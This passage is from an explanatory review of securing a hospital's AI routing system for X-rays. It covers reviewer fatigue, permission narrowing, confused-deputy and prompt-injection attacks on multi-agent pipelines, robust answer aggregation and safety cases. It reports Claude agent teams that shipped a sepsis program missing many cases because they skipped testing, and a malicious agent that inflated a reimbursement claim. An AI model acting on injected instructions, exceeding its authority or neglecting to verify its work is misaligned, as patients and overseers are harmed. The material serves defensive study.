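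FALCON learns this trade-off by reinforcement learning on simulated sessions of 100 or 200 cases. It earns a reward for each correct final answer, and penalties keep the expert's share of the work within a range that the operator sets. The researchers compared it with four routers that assume a fixed expert. The scores below are for CIFAR-100, the collection of small pictures used earlier, and are roughly the average accuracy as the expert's share goes from everything to nothing. All the routers had trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test:

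| Simulated expert | Best of the other routers | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Tires gradually | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases | 67.4 | 72.4 |

As expected, FALCON's advantage grows with the expert's fatigue. When the fatigue curves varied from session to session, FALCON led by 0.9 to 3.0 points on four image collections.

The simulated experts make mistakes at random, whatever the difficulty of the case. Every case tires them equally, and they never recover within a session. To check the results against real behavior, the researchers took a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to a simulated expert on colon-tissue images. FALCON again did best, but this tests one real curve rather than a real expert. In a hospital, the router would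 also underestimate the workload of a radiologist who had spent the morning on the phone, because it doesn't count that work.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, do not assume that accuracy follows any particular curve. *Expert drift* is any change in an expert's accuracy over time, including improvement, such as after lunch. Their router uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. With each new case, the network also receives a record of whether the expert was right on the last referral that was checked.

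The researchers built simulated experts from the accuracy records of three people who had labelled pictures. With these experts, a router that accounted for time was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than one that ignored it. When the researchers replayed the people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. They also tested the router on chest X-rays, using a fatigue pattern from a study of radiologists' working weeks. The score rose from 0.792 to 0.836, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of patients with and without a finding. That gain may overstate the practical benefit, because the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between methods visible.

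Most of the improvement came from learning when each expert usually gets worse. Removing all feedback about the expert's answers lowered the score on the picture task by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when an expert departed from the usual pattern, but it added at most 0.58 points. A hospital may be unable to use feedback to account for same-day fatigue, since a biopsy result can arrive weeks after the X-ray.

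This router, like Saketos and colleagues', gets feedback only on the cases it refers. If it stops referring cases to a radiologist whose accuracy drops in the morning, it can't detect a recovery by the afternoon. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally referring a case to check. They also warn that managers could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers, which would give the experts a reason to resist the system.

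### What measurements of real people show

The closest measurement to Turan's setting is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that used to ask its user to approve most commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with it and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

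Turan's curve therefore slopes in the right direction but starts far too high. Even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failures. The testers may have been less careful than users working on their own projects, because they had nothing at stake. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the study measured the decline by comparing different sessions. Anthropic was also using the study to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check.

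Radiologists do much better than this, but their errors also rise with workload. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) examines 643 errors in brain and spine imaging at an American hospital. The hospital found 1.34 errors per 1,000 studies on shifts with 19 or fewer studies, and 3.03 per 1,000 on shifts with 67 to 90.

Those rates are low partly because the hospital found errors only through corrected reports and random rechecks, so the ratio of the rates is more informative than the rates themselves. The ratio is also uncertain, because Ivanovic and colleagues did not adjust for shift length or study difficulty, and they chose the cutoffs that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate a difference. A more recent analysis of CT scans, described in Radiology Business' *Diagnostic errors occur mostly when radiologists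 exceed their average daily production*, compared radiologists with their own normal output. Most errors came on days when they exceeded it, while the time of day made no difference. That favors setting a limit for each person over one limit for everyone.

The largest study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no measurable fall in cancer detection across 200 consecutive readings. It followed 360 experts as they read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts' reading time fell from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Most of the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms.

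Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became more reluctant to call something suspicious, but not worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. English readers recall so many women that a small shift of this kind mainly removes false alarms. They also discuss a Norwegian screening study in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 readings, but cancers detected also fell by about 5%. The same shift could be much more harmful in a reviewer of software actions, because a reviewer who grows more reluctant to object will approve dangerous commands. A single reliability figure does not distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, so an operator should track them separately.

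The English experts also chose their own pace and breaks. Airport baggage screening suggests this matters. Screeners who could work for up to an hour and decide when to rest found as many simulated weapons as those limited to 20 minutes, but detection declined over time when the images came quickly. Neither FALCON nor Turan's model accounts for pace, since both count only completed cases. Sending a radiologist 60 X-rays to read at their own speed over a day may be safer than sending 30 within an hour.

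Controlled tests can also show the opposite of what happens in real work. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists became more likely to raise false alarms as the morning went on. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% to 72%, whereas in the English clinics that share rose during a session. Because the evidence is so mixed, an operator can't safely use a fatigue curve from another job and has to measure its own experts.

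### Fewer referrals and the errors nobody sees

The obvious remedy is to send people only the cases that need them. Claude Code's users approved 97% of individual permission prompts, which suggests that many were approving by habit, but they rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Some of them had probably changed their minds rather than caught errors, but asking about a whole plan once may still get more attention than asking about each of its 40 steps. Anthropic now uses an automated check to review most actions, and the software returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

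Halving the number of referrals may not halve the expert's workload, however. A good router keeps the easy cases away from the expert, so the remaining ones are harder, less varied and probably more tiring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that heavy use of automation erodes the skills that people need to supervise it. On that view, a radiologist who sees only the strangest 5% of X-rays may become less competent within two years, even if the lighter load makes them less tired in the short term.

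The main objection to referring fewer cases to people is that no one sees the errors in the rest. At Turan's best setting, 42% of dangerous actions still got through, some of them without any person looking at them. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, so having people review everything as well would have added very little. The objection is much stronger when the reviewers are accurate. A radiologist who catches most of what a model misses is worth consulting even if the extra cases cause some fatigue. For irreversible actions, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

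An operator can limit the unseen errors by checking a random sample of the cases that it didn't refer. Suppose the hospital releases 900 model readings a day, 1% of them wrong, and radiologists recheck 30. They will find an error on about one day in four. Over 20 working days, they will find about six errors in 600 readings, which is enough to reveal a large rise in the error rate but not a small one. The sample has to be random because radiologists who pick cases that look doubtful will learn little about errors the model made with high confidence. Rechecking also adds 30 readings a day to the workload that the hospital was trying to reduce.

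### More people, rest and test cases

If reliability falls as Turan assumes, extra reviewers help more than proportionally. One reviewer handling 100 cases has an average reliability of 56%. Two reviewers with 50 cases each average 87%, and four with 25 each never tire. But few hospitals can quadruple their number of radiologists. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* measured a fourfold rise in on-call workload between 2006 and 2020. The second reviewer may also be less accurate than the first, so the router may have to compare a tired best expert with a fresh second-best one.

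Rotation works only if the time away from the task is restful. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that limits shifts to 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. Its junior radiologists needed no more corrections at night than by day, but they also had fewer reports per hour at night, about 20 instead of 26, so rest may not be the only reason. Limiting shift length still seems worthwhile, because *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift.

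Frequent compulsory breaks are harder to justify because, in the English data, recall rates rose again after each break, which meant more false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose their own breaks. That advice suits experts who control their pace, but it would be less useful to a reviewer whose router keeps sending urgent cases, because the router in effect determines when that person can stop.

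To check whether these measures work, the hospital can give its radiologists unmarked old cases, as it would when testing an outside agent, provided that nobody applies the results to a current patient. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. If a radiologist is right 90% of the time and gets five test cases a day, ten days of results still have a margin of error of about eight points. The hospital would learn too slowly to detect one person's bad afternoon, but by combining results from several radiologists it could compare accuracy on early and late cases, or on quiet and busy days, and use those figures to set its referral limits.

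## Limiting what a wrongly chosen agent can do

Every router will sometimes pick the wrong agent. The harm depends largely on the agent's *authority*, meaning the data, tools and permissions it receives with the task. Suppose the hospital's router sends the billing agent a request to read a chest X-ray. If that agent can open any patient's file, the mistake exposes the scan to software, and perhaps to a vendor, with no reason to have it. If it can open only billing records, it can't do the task, and the hospital loses a little time.

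### Authority that shrinks as a task moves on

*Least privilege* is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. J. H. Saltzer and M. D. Schroeder described it in 1975 for programs whose behavior their designers had specified. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that an AI agent chooses its own steps, so nobody knows in advance exactly which permissions it will need. For example, it could draft a report from local records or send the same records to an outside analysis service.

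The operator can still set an outer limit. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system that recalculates this limit whenever one agent passes work to another. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use ($R$), the types of action it may take ($A$), the classes of data it may handle ($D$), and the combinations of actions it may not perform ($X$). When one agent delegates to another, the resources and prohibited combinations in the new scope are

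$$R_{\text{new}}=R_{\text{giver}}\cap R_{\text{role}},\qquad X_{\text{new}}=X_{\text{giver}}\cup X_{\text{role}}$$

where "giver" marks the delegating agent's scope and "role" marks the limits of the receiving agent's role. Actions and data follow the same rule as resources. Permissions survive only if they are on both lists, while prohibitions accumulate. For the misrouted X-ray, the calculation looks like this:

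| | Authority attached to the task | Billing agent's role | What the billing agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | This X-ray, the referral note | Invoices, insurance details | Nothing |
| Actions | Read, write a report | Read, send an invoice | Read |
| Data | Clinical | Financial | Nothing |

The billing agent has permission to read, but there is nothing available for it to read. This protects the scan only if the router sends a reference to it and leaves the image in the archive, because the billing agent receives any image included in the message itself.

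Narrower permissions also do little when the wrongly chosen agent's role permits the task. If the router sends an image of a collapsed lung to the general model instead of the specialist, the general model is permitted to read it, and the patient gets a worse reading.

Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach never grow as a task moves down the chain. The proof requires each agent to inherit a running total of what earlier agents have spent from a shared budget. Separate limits for each agent would not be enough because, as Wei and Xiong note, two agents that may each make one purchase will make two in total. The guarantee's value also depends on how much authority the orchestrator has, since an attacker who controls it can use everything it holds. The hospital should therefore give the orchestrator authority for one task at a time and no standing access to the archive.

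Muruaga's system has a list of prohibited combinations of actions, including actions that are harmless alone, such as reading patient files and sending email. Once an agent has taken the first action in a combination, the system blocks the second.

To test the system, Muruaga inserted malicious tool calls directly into agents' work, as if an attacker had full control of the model. On AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks that sent data out fell from 75–100% to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered things such as calendars or payments.

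These results depend on a complete list of prohibited combinations. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, leaving a single pair off the list let 39.9% of data-theft attacks through. Even with the full list, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded, because they needed only one action that the agent had permission to take. The restrictions also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 13.9 percentage points under the strictest setting and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

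### Broad rights in the service of someone with none

The billing agent can't open the X-ray, but it can ask for it from the records agent, which can open everything. If the records agent sends the image, it has become a confused deputy, like the orchestrators that Triedman and colleagues tricked into running malicious code. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own permission for a resource to serve a user who lacks that permission. For example, an employee who can't open the personnel database might ask an assistant with administrator rights for everyone's salary.

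Reid and colleagues say language models are especially prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. Telling the records agent to be careful would leave the decision to the model, so it is safer for the archive to check the authority of everyone in the chain. The request would then carry only the billing agent's rights, and the archive would refuse it.

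To do this, the archive needs proof of who started the task and what they authorized. A signed agent card identifies an agent but doesn't limit what others may hand to it. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the Agent2Agent protocol, found that A2A reveals neither the original requester nor the chain of delegation. It also found that an agent in the middle of a chain can keep the credentials it forwards and reuse them later.

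Several proposals fill this gap with tokens that each holder can narrow but not widen. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), every agent signs the token it passes on. The system that receives a request works back from the last token to the first, checking that each signature is valid, that each token is no broader than the one before it in the chain, and that nobody has revoked any of them. *AIP* (2026) notes that with OAuth, the most common way of granting software access to an account, only the server that issued a token can narrow it.

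Checking for revocation on every request is useful after a task is misrouted. Once the hospital notices the mistake and sends the X-ray elsewhere, the first agent should lose access immediately, even if it is halfway through the task. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may also keep running after the operator has shut down their supervising agent.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested this kind of chain in a simulated medical reimbursement. A patient's agent authorizes a claim, a hospital's agent validates it, and an insurer's agent makes the final decision. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation, altered amounts and replayed requests. It accepted the remaining one, in which the hospital's agent was given an extra permission to approve the reimbursement. The system checked only which agents were in the chain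 and their order, not whether authority had grown along the way.

In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent turned malicious and raised the claim's maximum from €120 to €9,000. The insurer's checks of identity, integrity and delegation path all passed. The parties protected the authorization with one shared secret key, so any of them could rewrite it and produce a valid authentication code. If the patient's agent had signed the authorization with its own private key, the hospital's agent could not have forged a new authorization.

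*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing permissions at every step as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a consensus. The logic is sound, but nobody seems to have tested it yet in a large system with many vendors.

### What a delegator has to settle

Permissions are only one of the things to agree on before handing over a task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, set out a broader framework for delegation among AI agents and people. Its main requirements could apply to an X-ray as follows:

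| | What the framework proposes | A possible version for an X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Split the work until someone can check each part, and specify roles and limits | One image, one question, a fixed report format |
| Authority | In high-stakes work, grant access only for the task and narrow it at each delegation | Read access to this scan until the report arrives |
| Monitoring | Agree beforehand on what the agent will report and how often | A notice when the agent opens the scan and when it finishes |
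| Verification | Agree on the evidence of completion before work starts | A second reading for any suspected collapsed lung |
| Responsibility | Make each agent answer for those it delegates to | The vendor is liable for its subcontractors |

The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Tests by Muruaga and by Donno and colleagues give some support to the part about authority. Those tests do not cover the more ambitious parts, including markets in which agents bid for tasks, deposits that agents lose for bad work, and automatic withdrawal of permissions when an agent's reputation drops.

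The rule about splitting tasks suits programming, where automated tests can check each part, better than it suits reading X-rays. The hospital can automatically check that a report is complete and concerns the right patient, but checking whether the reading is correct usually takes another reader. If that reader is the radiologist, the check uses up the time that routing was supposed to save.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that outside agents provide cryptographic proofs that a particular program ran correctly on particular data. If such proofs were practical for large models, a vendor could show that it had used the model the hospital approved, but not that the model had read the X-ray correctly.

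Monitoring gets harder when the vendor's agent delegates part of the work, because the hospital may have no contact with the subcontractor. Under the framework, the vendor's agent monitors the subcontractor and sends the hospital a signed summary. The vendor has a reason to make that summary flattering, so the framework also calls for an outside party to certify how the vendor monitors its subcontractors.

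### How much each defense contributes

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested limits on authority alongside three other defenses in a six-agent system they built to analyze financial documents. An orchestrator directs agents that retrieve documents, run code, analyze results, check compliance and write the output. The attacker controls some of the content the agents read, but none of the agents themselves.

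The researchers tried 14 attack routes with 50 malicious texts each. Three routes go through user input, four through tool output, four through messages between agents, and three through the orchestrator's coordination. In one of the last three, misrouting, injected text made the orchestrator send work to an unsuitable agent, such as compliance work to the code agent, in 32% of attempts.

The defenses were:

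- signing every message and recording which agents contributed to it;
- filtering text as it enters or leaves each agent;
- restricting each agent's tools to its role, through the infrastructure rather than the prompt;
- watching for unusual patterns of communication.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Defense | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
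|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Filtering | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Restricted tools | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Watching for anomalies | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Paul and Nandy report that overall success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Averaging the top row over the 14 routes gives 31.2%, but averaging the bottom row gives 3.2%, so one of the published figures is probably wrong, though the reduction is large either way.

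Restricting tools was less effective than the other defenses by this measure, but it blocked every attempt in the tests to use a tool outside an agent's role. The attacks that still worked presumably corrupted what an agent wrote, which is harmful if another agent or a doctor relies on it. An operator therefore needs both restricted tools and other defenses that reduce how often agents are deceived.

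The result for signing looks too good to generalize. A signature stops an outsider from forging a message, but the honest agents in Triedman and colleagues' attack would have signed their misleading reports. Signing might still help if the next agent uses the record of contributors to treat such reports with suspicion.

The attack texts also stayed the same throughout the tests, but Paul and Nandy cite research in which attackers who adapted to a defense succeeded more than 85% of the time. The models dated from 2024. The defenses added only 225 milliseconds to a process that took 4.8 seconds.

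### Combining several agents' answers

Restricted permissions can't stop an agent from returning a wrong answer. One remedy is to give the same task to several agents and combine their answers, but the protection depends on how the answers are combined. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) reports tests in which two malicious agents in a group of ten could often control the result. When the attacker knew how the system worked, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing ways of combining answers, such as having a language model summarize them all.

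The SecMAS defense picks the answer that agrees best with most of the others. It converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar each pair of embeddings is. For $m$ agents, of which at most $f$ are malicious, SecMAS scores each answer by summing its similarities to the $m-f-2$ answers most like it, then picks the answer with the highest score.

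If two of ten agents are malicious, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the six answers closest to it. Suppose the eight honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the malicious ones, and the two malicious answers are identical, with a similarity of 1.0. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A malicious answer scores 1.0 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.0, so it loses even though it matches the other malicious answer exactly.

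Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS on 500 tasks from five fields, including healthcare. Attacks almost never succeeded, even when the attacker knew the rule and had seen the honest answers. The researchers also prove that, with probability greater than $1-m\,e^{-\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2}$, the chosen answer's similarity to the correct one is greater than

$$1-C^2\epsilon,\qquad C=1+2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}$$

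Here $\sigma$ describes how far honest answers tend to be from the correct one, and $\epsilon$ is any positive margin. For ten agents and two attackers, $C^2$ is about 10.2. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $\sigma$ is 0.005, the similarity is above about 0.80 with at least 99.7% probability. If $\sigma$ doubles to 0.01, the probability bound falls below zero, so it no longer guarantees anything. The method therefore needs an honest majority whose answers are nearly always close to the correct one.

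The tests also gave SecMAS the correct number of attackers, which an operator wouldn't know. In the targeted attacks, the false answer differed substantially from the true one. However, two X-ray reports that differ only in "left" and "right" could have very similar embeddings, so SecMAS might not reliably choose between them.

Redundancy fails when agents share a weakness. Suppose six of the ten agents run on the same model, which misreads a certain kind of X-ray. If those six answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.4 to the four correct ones, a wrong answer scores 5.15 and a correct one 3.9, so SecMAS picks a wrong answer even without an attacker.

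The same problem limits simple voting. If three agents are each wrong on 10% of X-rays and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if 5% of X-rays fool all three, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time, and adding agents with the same flaw doesn't help. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence on a few underlying models.

Different models can also fail together because they receive the same false information, such as a referral note that an attacker has altered. The hospital should vary the models and, where possible, their inputs, for example by giving one model the image without the note. If the models disagree, the radiologist can decide, although an attacker could then cause disagreements to fill the radiologist's queue. Running ten agents on every task would also use up most of the money that routing saves, so redundancy makes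 most sense for decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

### Who checks the whole result

Adding agents can make each one less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents had to choose between them.

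In each test, either a single agent did all the work or a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, with all agents running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

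The cause seems to have been *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. The researchers estimated how much better other arrangements did than the basic team, and how much of the gain came from more testing, noticing and fixing:

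| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Part of the gain explained by those behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 62% |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them check more. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety.

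This evidence covers only Claude models, and another Claude model labelled the behaviors after being shown each run's outcome, which could have affected the labels. In a second task, building a news recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. Still, the sepsis result fits a risk in the hospital's system. If one agent reads the X-ray, another writes the report and a third sends it, each may do its part correctly while none checks that the report belongs to the right patient.

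Naming a safety lead conflicts somewhat with least privilege, because an agent that can change everything is the one an attacker would most like to control. The hospital could let its safety lead inspect every step and stop the task, but not edit reports or send data outside. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead could fix problems directly, so it isn't clear that one with fewer powers would work as well.

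Legal responsibility must rest with a person or an organization, since software can't pay damages. Tomašev and colleagues propose points in a long delegation chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person who started the task for new authority. They also warn against adding human experts mainly to take the blame. A radiologist who has to sign hundreds of AI readings a day without time to look at the images would be in that position.

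## The safety case for delegating through a router

Before the hospital starts using its router, someone has to decide whether these defenses together make it safe enough. Engineers in other industries make such decisions with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise construction have since taken it up.

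### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *claim* as a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* establishes facts that people can trust, such as test results, and an *argument* is the explanation of why those facts support the claim.

Suppose the hospital claims that the general model misses fewer than 2% of collapsed lungs, and its evidence is a test in which the model missed 9 out of 1,000. The hospital also needs an argument for why a result on old X-rays should apply to next month's patients. It might argue that it will use the same scanners, see a similar mix of patients and run the same version of the model. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published AI safety case for attaching evidence to a claim with no argument in between. Here, leaving out the argument would hide the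 assumption that the vendor hasn't changed the model.

Work on a safety case starts with a list of hazards. Engineers eliminate each hazard if they can and reduce its likelihood or severity if they can't. A named person, the *risk owner*, then either accepts the remaining risk or pays to reduce it further. British regulation requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop once further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

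Safety engineers call it "paper safety" when people write a safety case only to justify a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk this because their safety cases focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence.

No published safety case seems to cover a system that routes tasks among models and people. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies available by August 2025. The approaches they compare with their own include general guidance for advanced models, ways to keep a case up to date, and a template for showing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Their worked example is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. A case for the hospital therefore has to be pieced together from research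 on the separate parts of a routed system.

### The hospital's claim and its six premises

The top claim could be that the router's delegation decisions will lead to serious harm in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. The claim would cover chest X-rays of adults referred by the hospital's own doctors, at up to 1,000 cases a day. It would apply even if an attacker could write in referral notes, alter images by up to 8 gray levels and submit extra cases.

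The wording sets the context and leaves a good deal out. It doesn't cover children, an attacker who controls the router's server, or mistakes that the right agent would have made anyway. Six premises support the claim:

| Premise | What the hospital has to show |
|---|---|
| Routing | The router keeps to the policy under the stated attack |
| Safeguards | Every agent that a case can reach meets a minimum standard |
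| Descriptions | The router's information about each agent is true |
| Capacity | The agents can handle the load, and a full queue fails safely |
| Authority | A wrongly chosen agent can do only limited damage |
| Monitoring | The hospital finds violations in time to prevent or repair harm |

The routing premise depends on the premise about descriptions, because a router with false information can't follow the policy reliably. Safeguards and authority matter most when routing fails. Monitoring limits how long any other premise can be false without anyone noticing.

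### Routing, safeguards and descriptions

The best evidence for the routing premise comes from two defenses. RerouteGuard, a filter by Zhang and colleagues, caught nearly all triggers in its main tests, and SARD, a training method by Montreuil and colleagues, reduced the damage from altered images. But attackers can adapt to both. Testing more attacks can't fully rule this out, because there is always another attack to try.

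A better reply is to take the most dangerous decisions away from the trained router. If a fixed rule sends every emergency department X-ray to the specialist model or the radiologist, and the department's own system supplies the label, no wording in a note can send one to the general model. The premise then depends on the trained router only where a wrong choice is less dangerous.

If the hospital rents its router from another company, that company could also be the attacker. *VeriRouter* (2026) considers a router operator that charges for the advertised service while using cheaper models, favors affiliated models, or inserts sponsored content. Its protocol lets a customer verify that the router followed its declared rules for a given request, without seeing the router's private data. The protocol assumes that the model providers don't collude with the operator. It wouldn't detect a trigger,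 because a router that follows its rules on a manipulated request still passes the check.

The hospital's best evidence for the safeguards premise would come from testing each agent directly. Zhang and colleagues' SCRouter can't replace these tests because it predicts which model is safer for a request, not whether any of them is safe enough.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that testing alone can't provide systematic assurance, because nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail. It cites a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored 30.4% on safe behavior and 68.4% on safe content, so an agent that refuses to write something harmful may still do something harmful with its tools.

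The hospital can answer much of this objection by narrowing the model's task. A model that receives one image, answers one question and has no tools can fail in far fewer ways than a general assistant. If it makes no dangerous errors in 3,000 randomly chosen test cases, the hospital can be about 95% confident that its true rate of such errors is below one in 1,000 for similar cases.

Agents that pass their own tests can still fail when they work together. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, describes how truthful reports can lead a group of agents to a false belief and how harmless prompt fragments can become harmful when combined. The hospital therefore has to test the assembled system as well as its parts.

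The best language-model judge in *We Have All the Cards* caught nearly all altered agent cards, but no judge can confirm a plausible claim from the card alone. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* showed how easily a description's wording sways a choice. Because the hospital has only three agents, it can write their descriptions itself from measured results. A service that hires unfamiliar agents from the open web can't easily do that, so its safety case would need a weaker top claim, perhaps one limited to tasks that do little harm if they go wrong.

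### Capacity, authority and monitoring

*Capacity Planning for Resource-Constrained Clinical LLM Serving* (2026) compared two routing rules in a medical setting where strong-model capacity was scarce. The rule that protected this capacity cut queue delay by 29% and raised throughput by 13% under normal load, and also did better under overload.

However, ordinary overload differs from an attack, and Yang and colleagues found little systematic evidence about attackers who exhaust shared resources. Attackers can overload people too. Turan notes that flooding analysts with alerts to hide malicious activity is already a well-known tactic in computer security.

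The hospital doesn't have to predict the largest possible flood if it has a safe plan for a full queue. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that limit, the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or brings in more reviewers. In the hospital, urgent X-rays could go to a second radiologist while routine ones wait. The hospital would also have to forbid the system from releasing readings without review just because the queue is full. During a large enough attack, some patients would wait for days, which is safe only if no urgent cases are hidden among the routine ones.

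Wei and Xiong support the authority premise with a proof, similar to Muruaga's, that authority can't grow as agents pass a task along. The proof depends on conditions that an operator could easily fail to meet. An agent's credential must list specific permissions rather than a general label such as "radiology", and the system that checks the credential must be able to interpret that list. If agents share a limit, the system must also reserve each agent's part in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last of it.

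The main difficulty is that misreading an X-ray requires no extra permission. The hospital can reduce this problem by requiring a separate permission to release an unreviewed report. The general model could then draft a report on any X-ray but release unreviewed reports only for certain routine ones. If an urgent X-ray reached the model by mistake, a second reader would see the draft before anyone acted on it. The drawback is that the second reader's time counts against capacity.

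Monitoring may work well and still be too slow. Random rechecks can reveal a rising error rate within weeks, but a patient with a collapsed lung can't wait that long. How quickly monitoring must catch an error depends on the harm the error could cause. Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks with irreversible effects need stricter controls than tasks whose effects someone can undo. The hospital should therefore check urgent readings before it releases them and can sample routine ones afterwards.

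Yang and colleagues propose five questions for any claimed defense. For an automated check on every report before release, the hospital's answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which attack path does it block? | Text in notes that sends urgent X-rays to the general model |
| What can it observe? | The note, the router's choice and the draft report |
| What can it change, and when? | It can hold the report until a radiologist has read the X-ray |
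| What must remain trustworthy? | The routing log and the emergency department's records |
| What can the hospital repair afterwards? | It can reread affected X-rays and call patients back |

The last answer matters because stopping an attack doesn't undo its effects. If a wrong reading is already in a patient's file, other doctors and agents may rely on it long after the hospital has blocked the trigger. Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

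### Why the chances do not simply multiply

It is tempting to estimate the overall risk by multiplying the chances that each protection fails. Suppose the router misroutes 2% of cases, the general model misreads 30%, and it has authority to release 10% without review. If harm requires all three and they are independent, the chance is

$$0.02\times0.3\times0.1=0.0006$$

That is six cases in 10,000, which is within the hospital's limit of one in 1,000.

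An attacker can make the failures coincide. At the same rates, 10,000 cases would include 200 that are misrouted, 3,000 that the general model would misread and 1,000 that it may release without review. If the failures were independent, about six cases would be in all three groups. But an attacker who knows which images the general model misreads can add triggers to those cases and label them as the routine kind that needs no review. All 200 misrouted cases could then cause harm, a rate of 0.02, which is 20 times the hospital's limit.

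In general, whatever the dependence between failures $A$, $B$ and $C$,

$$P(A\text{ and }B\text{ and }C)\le\min\{P(A),P(B),P(C)\}$$

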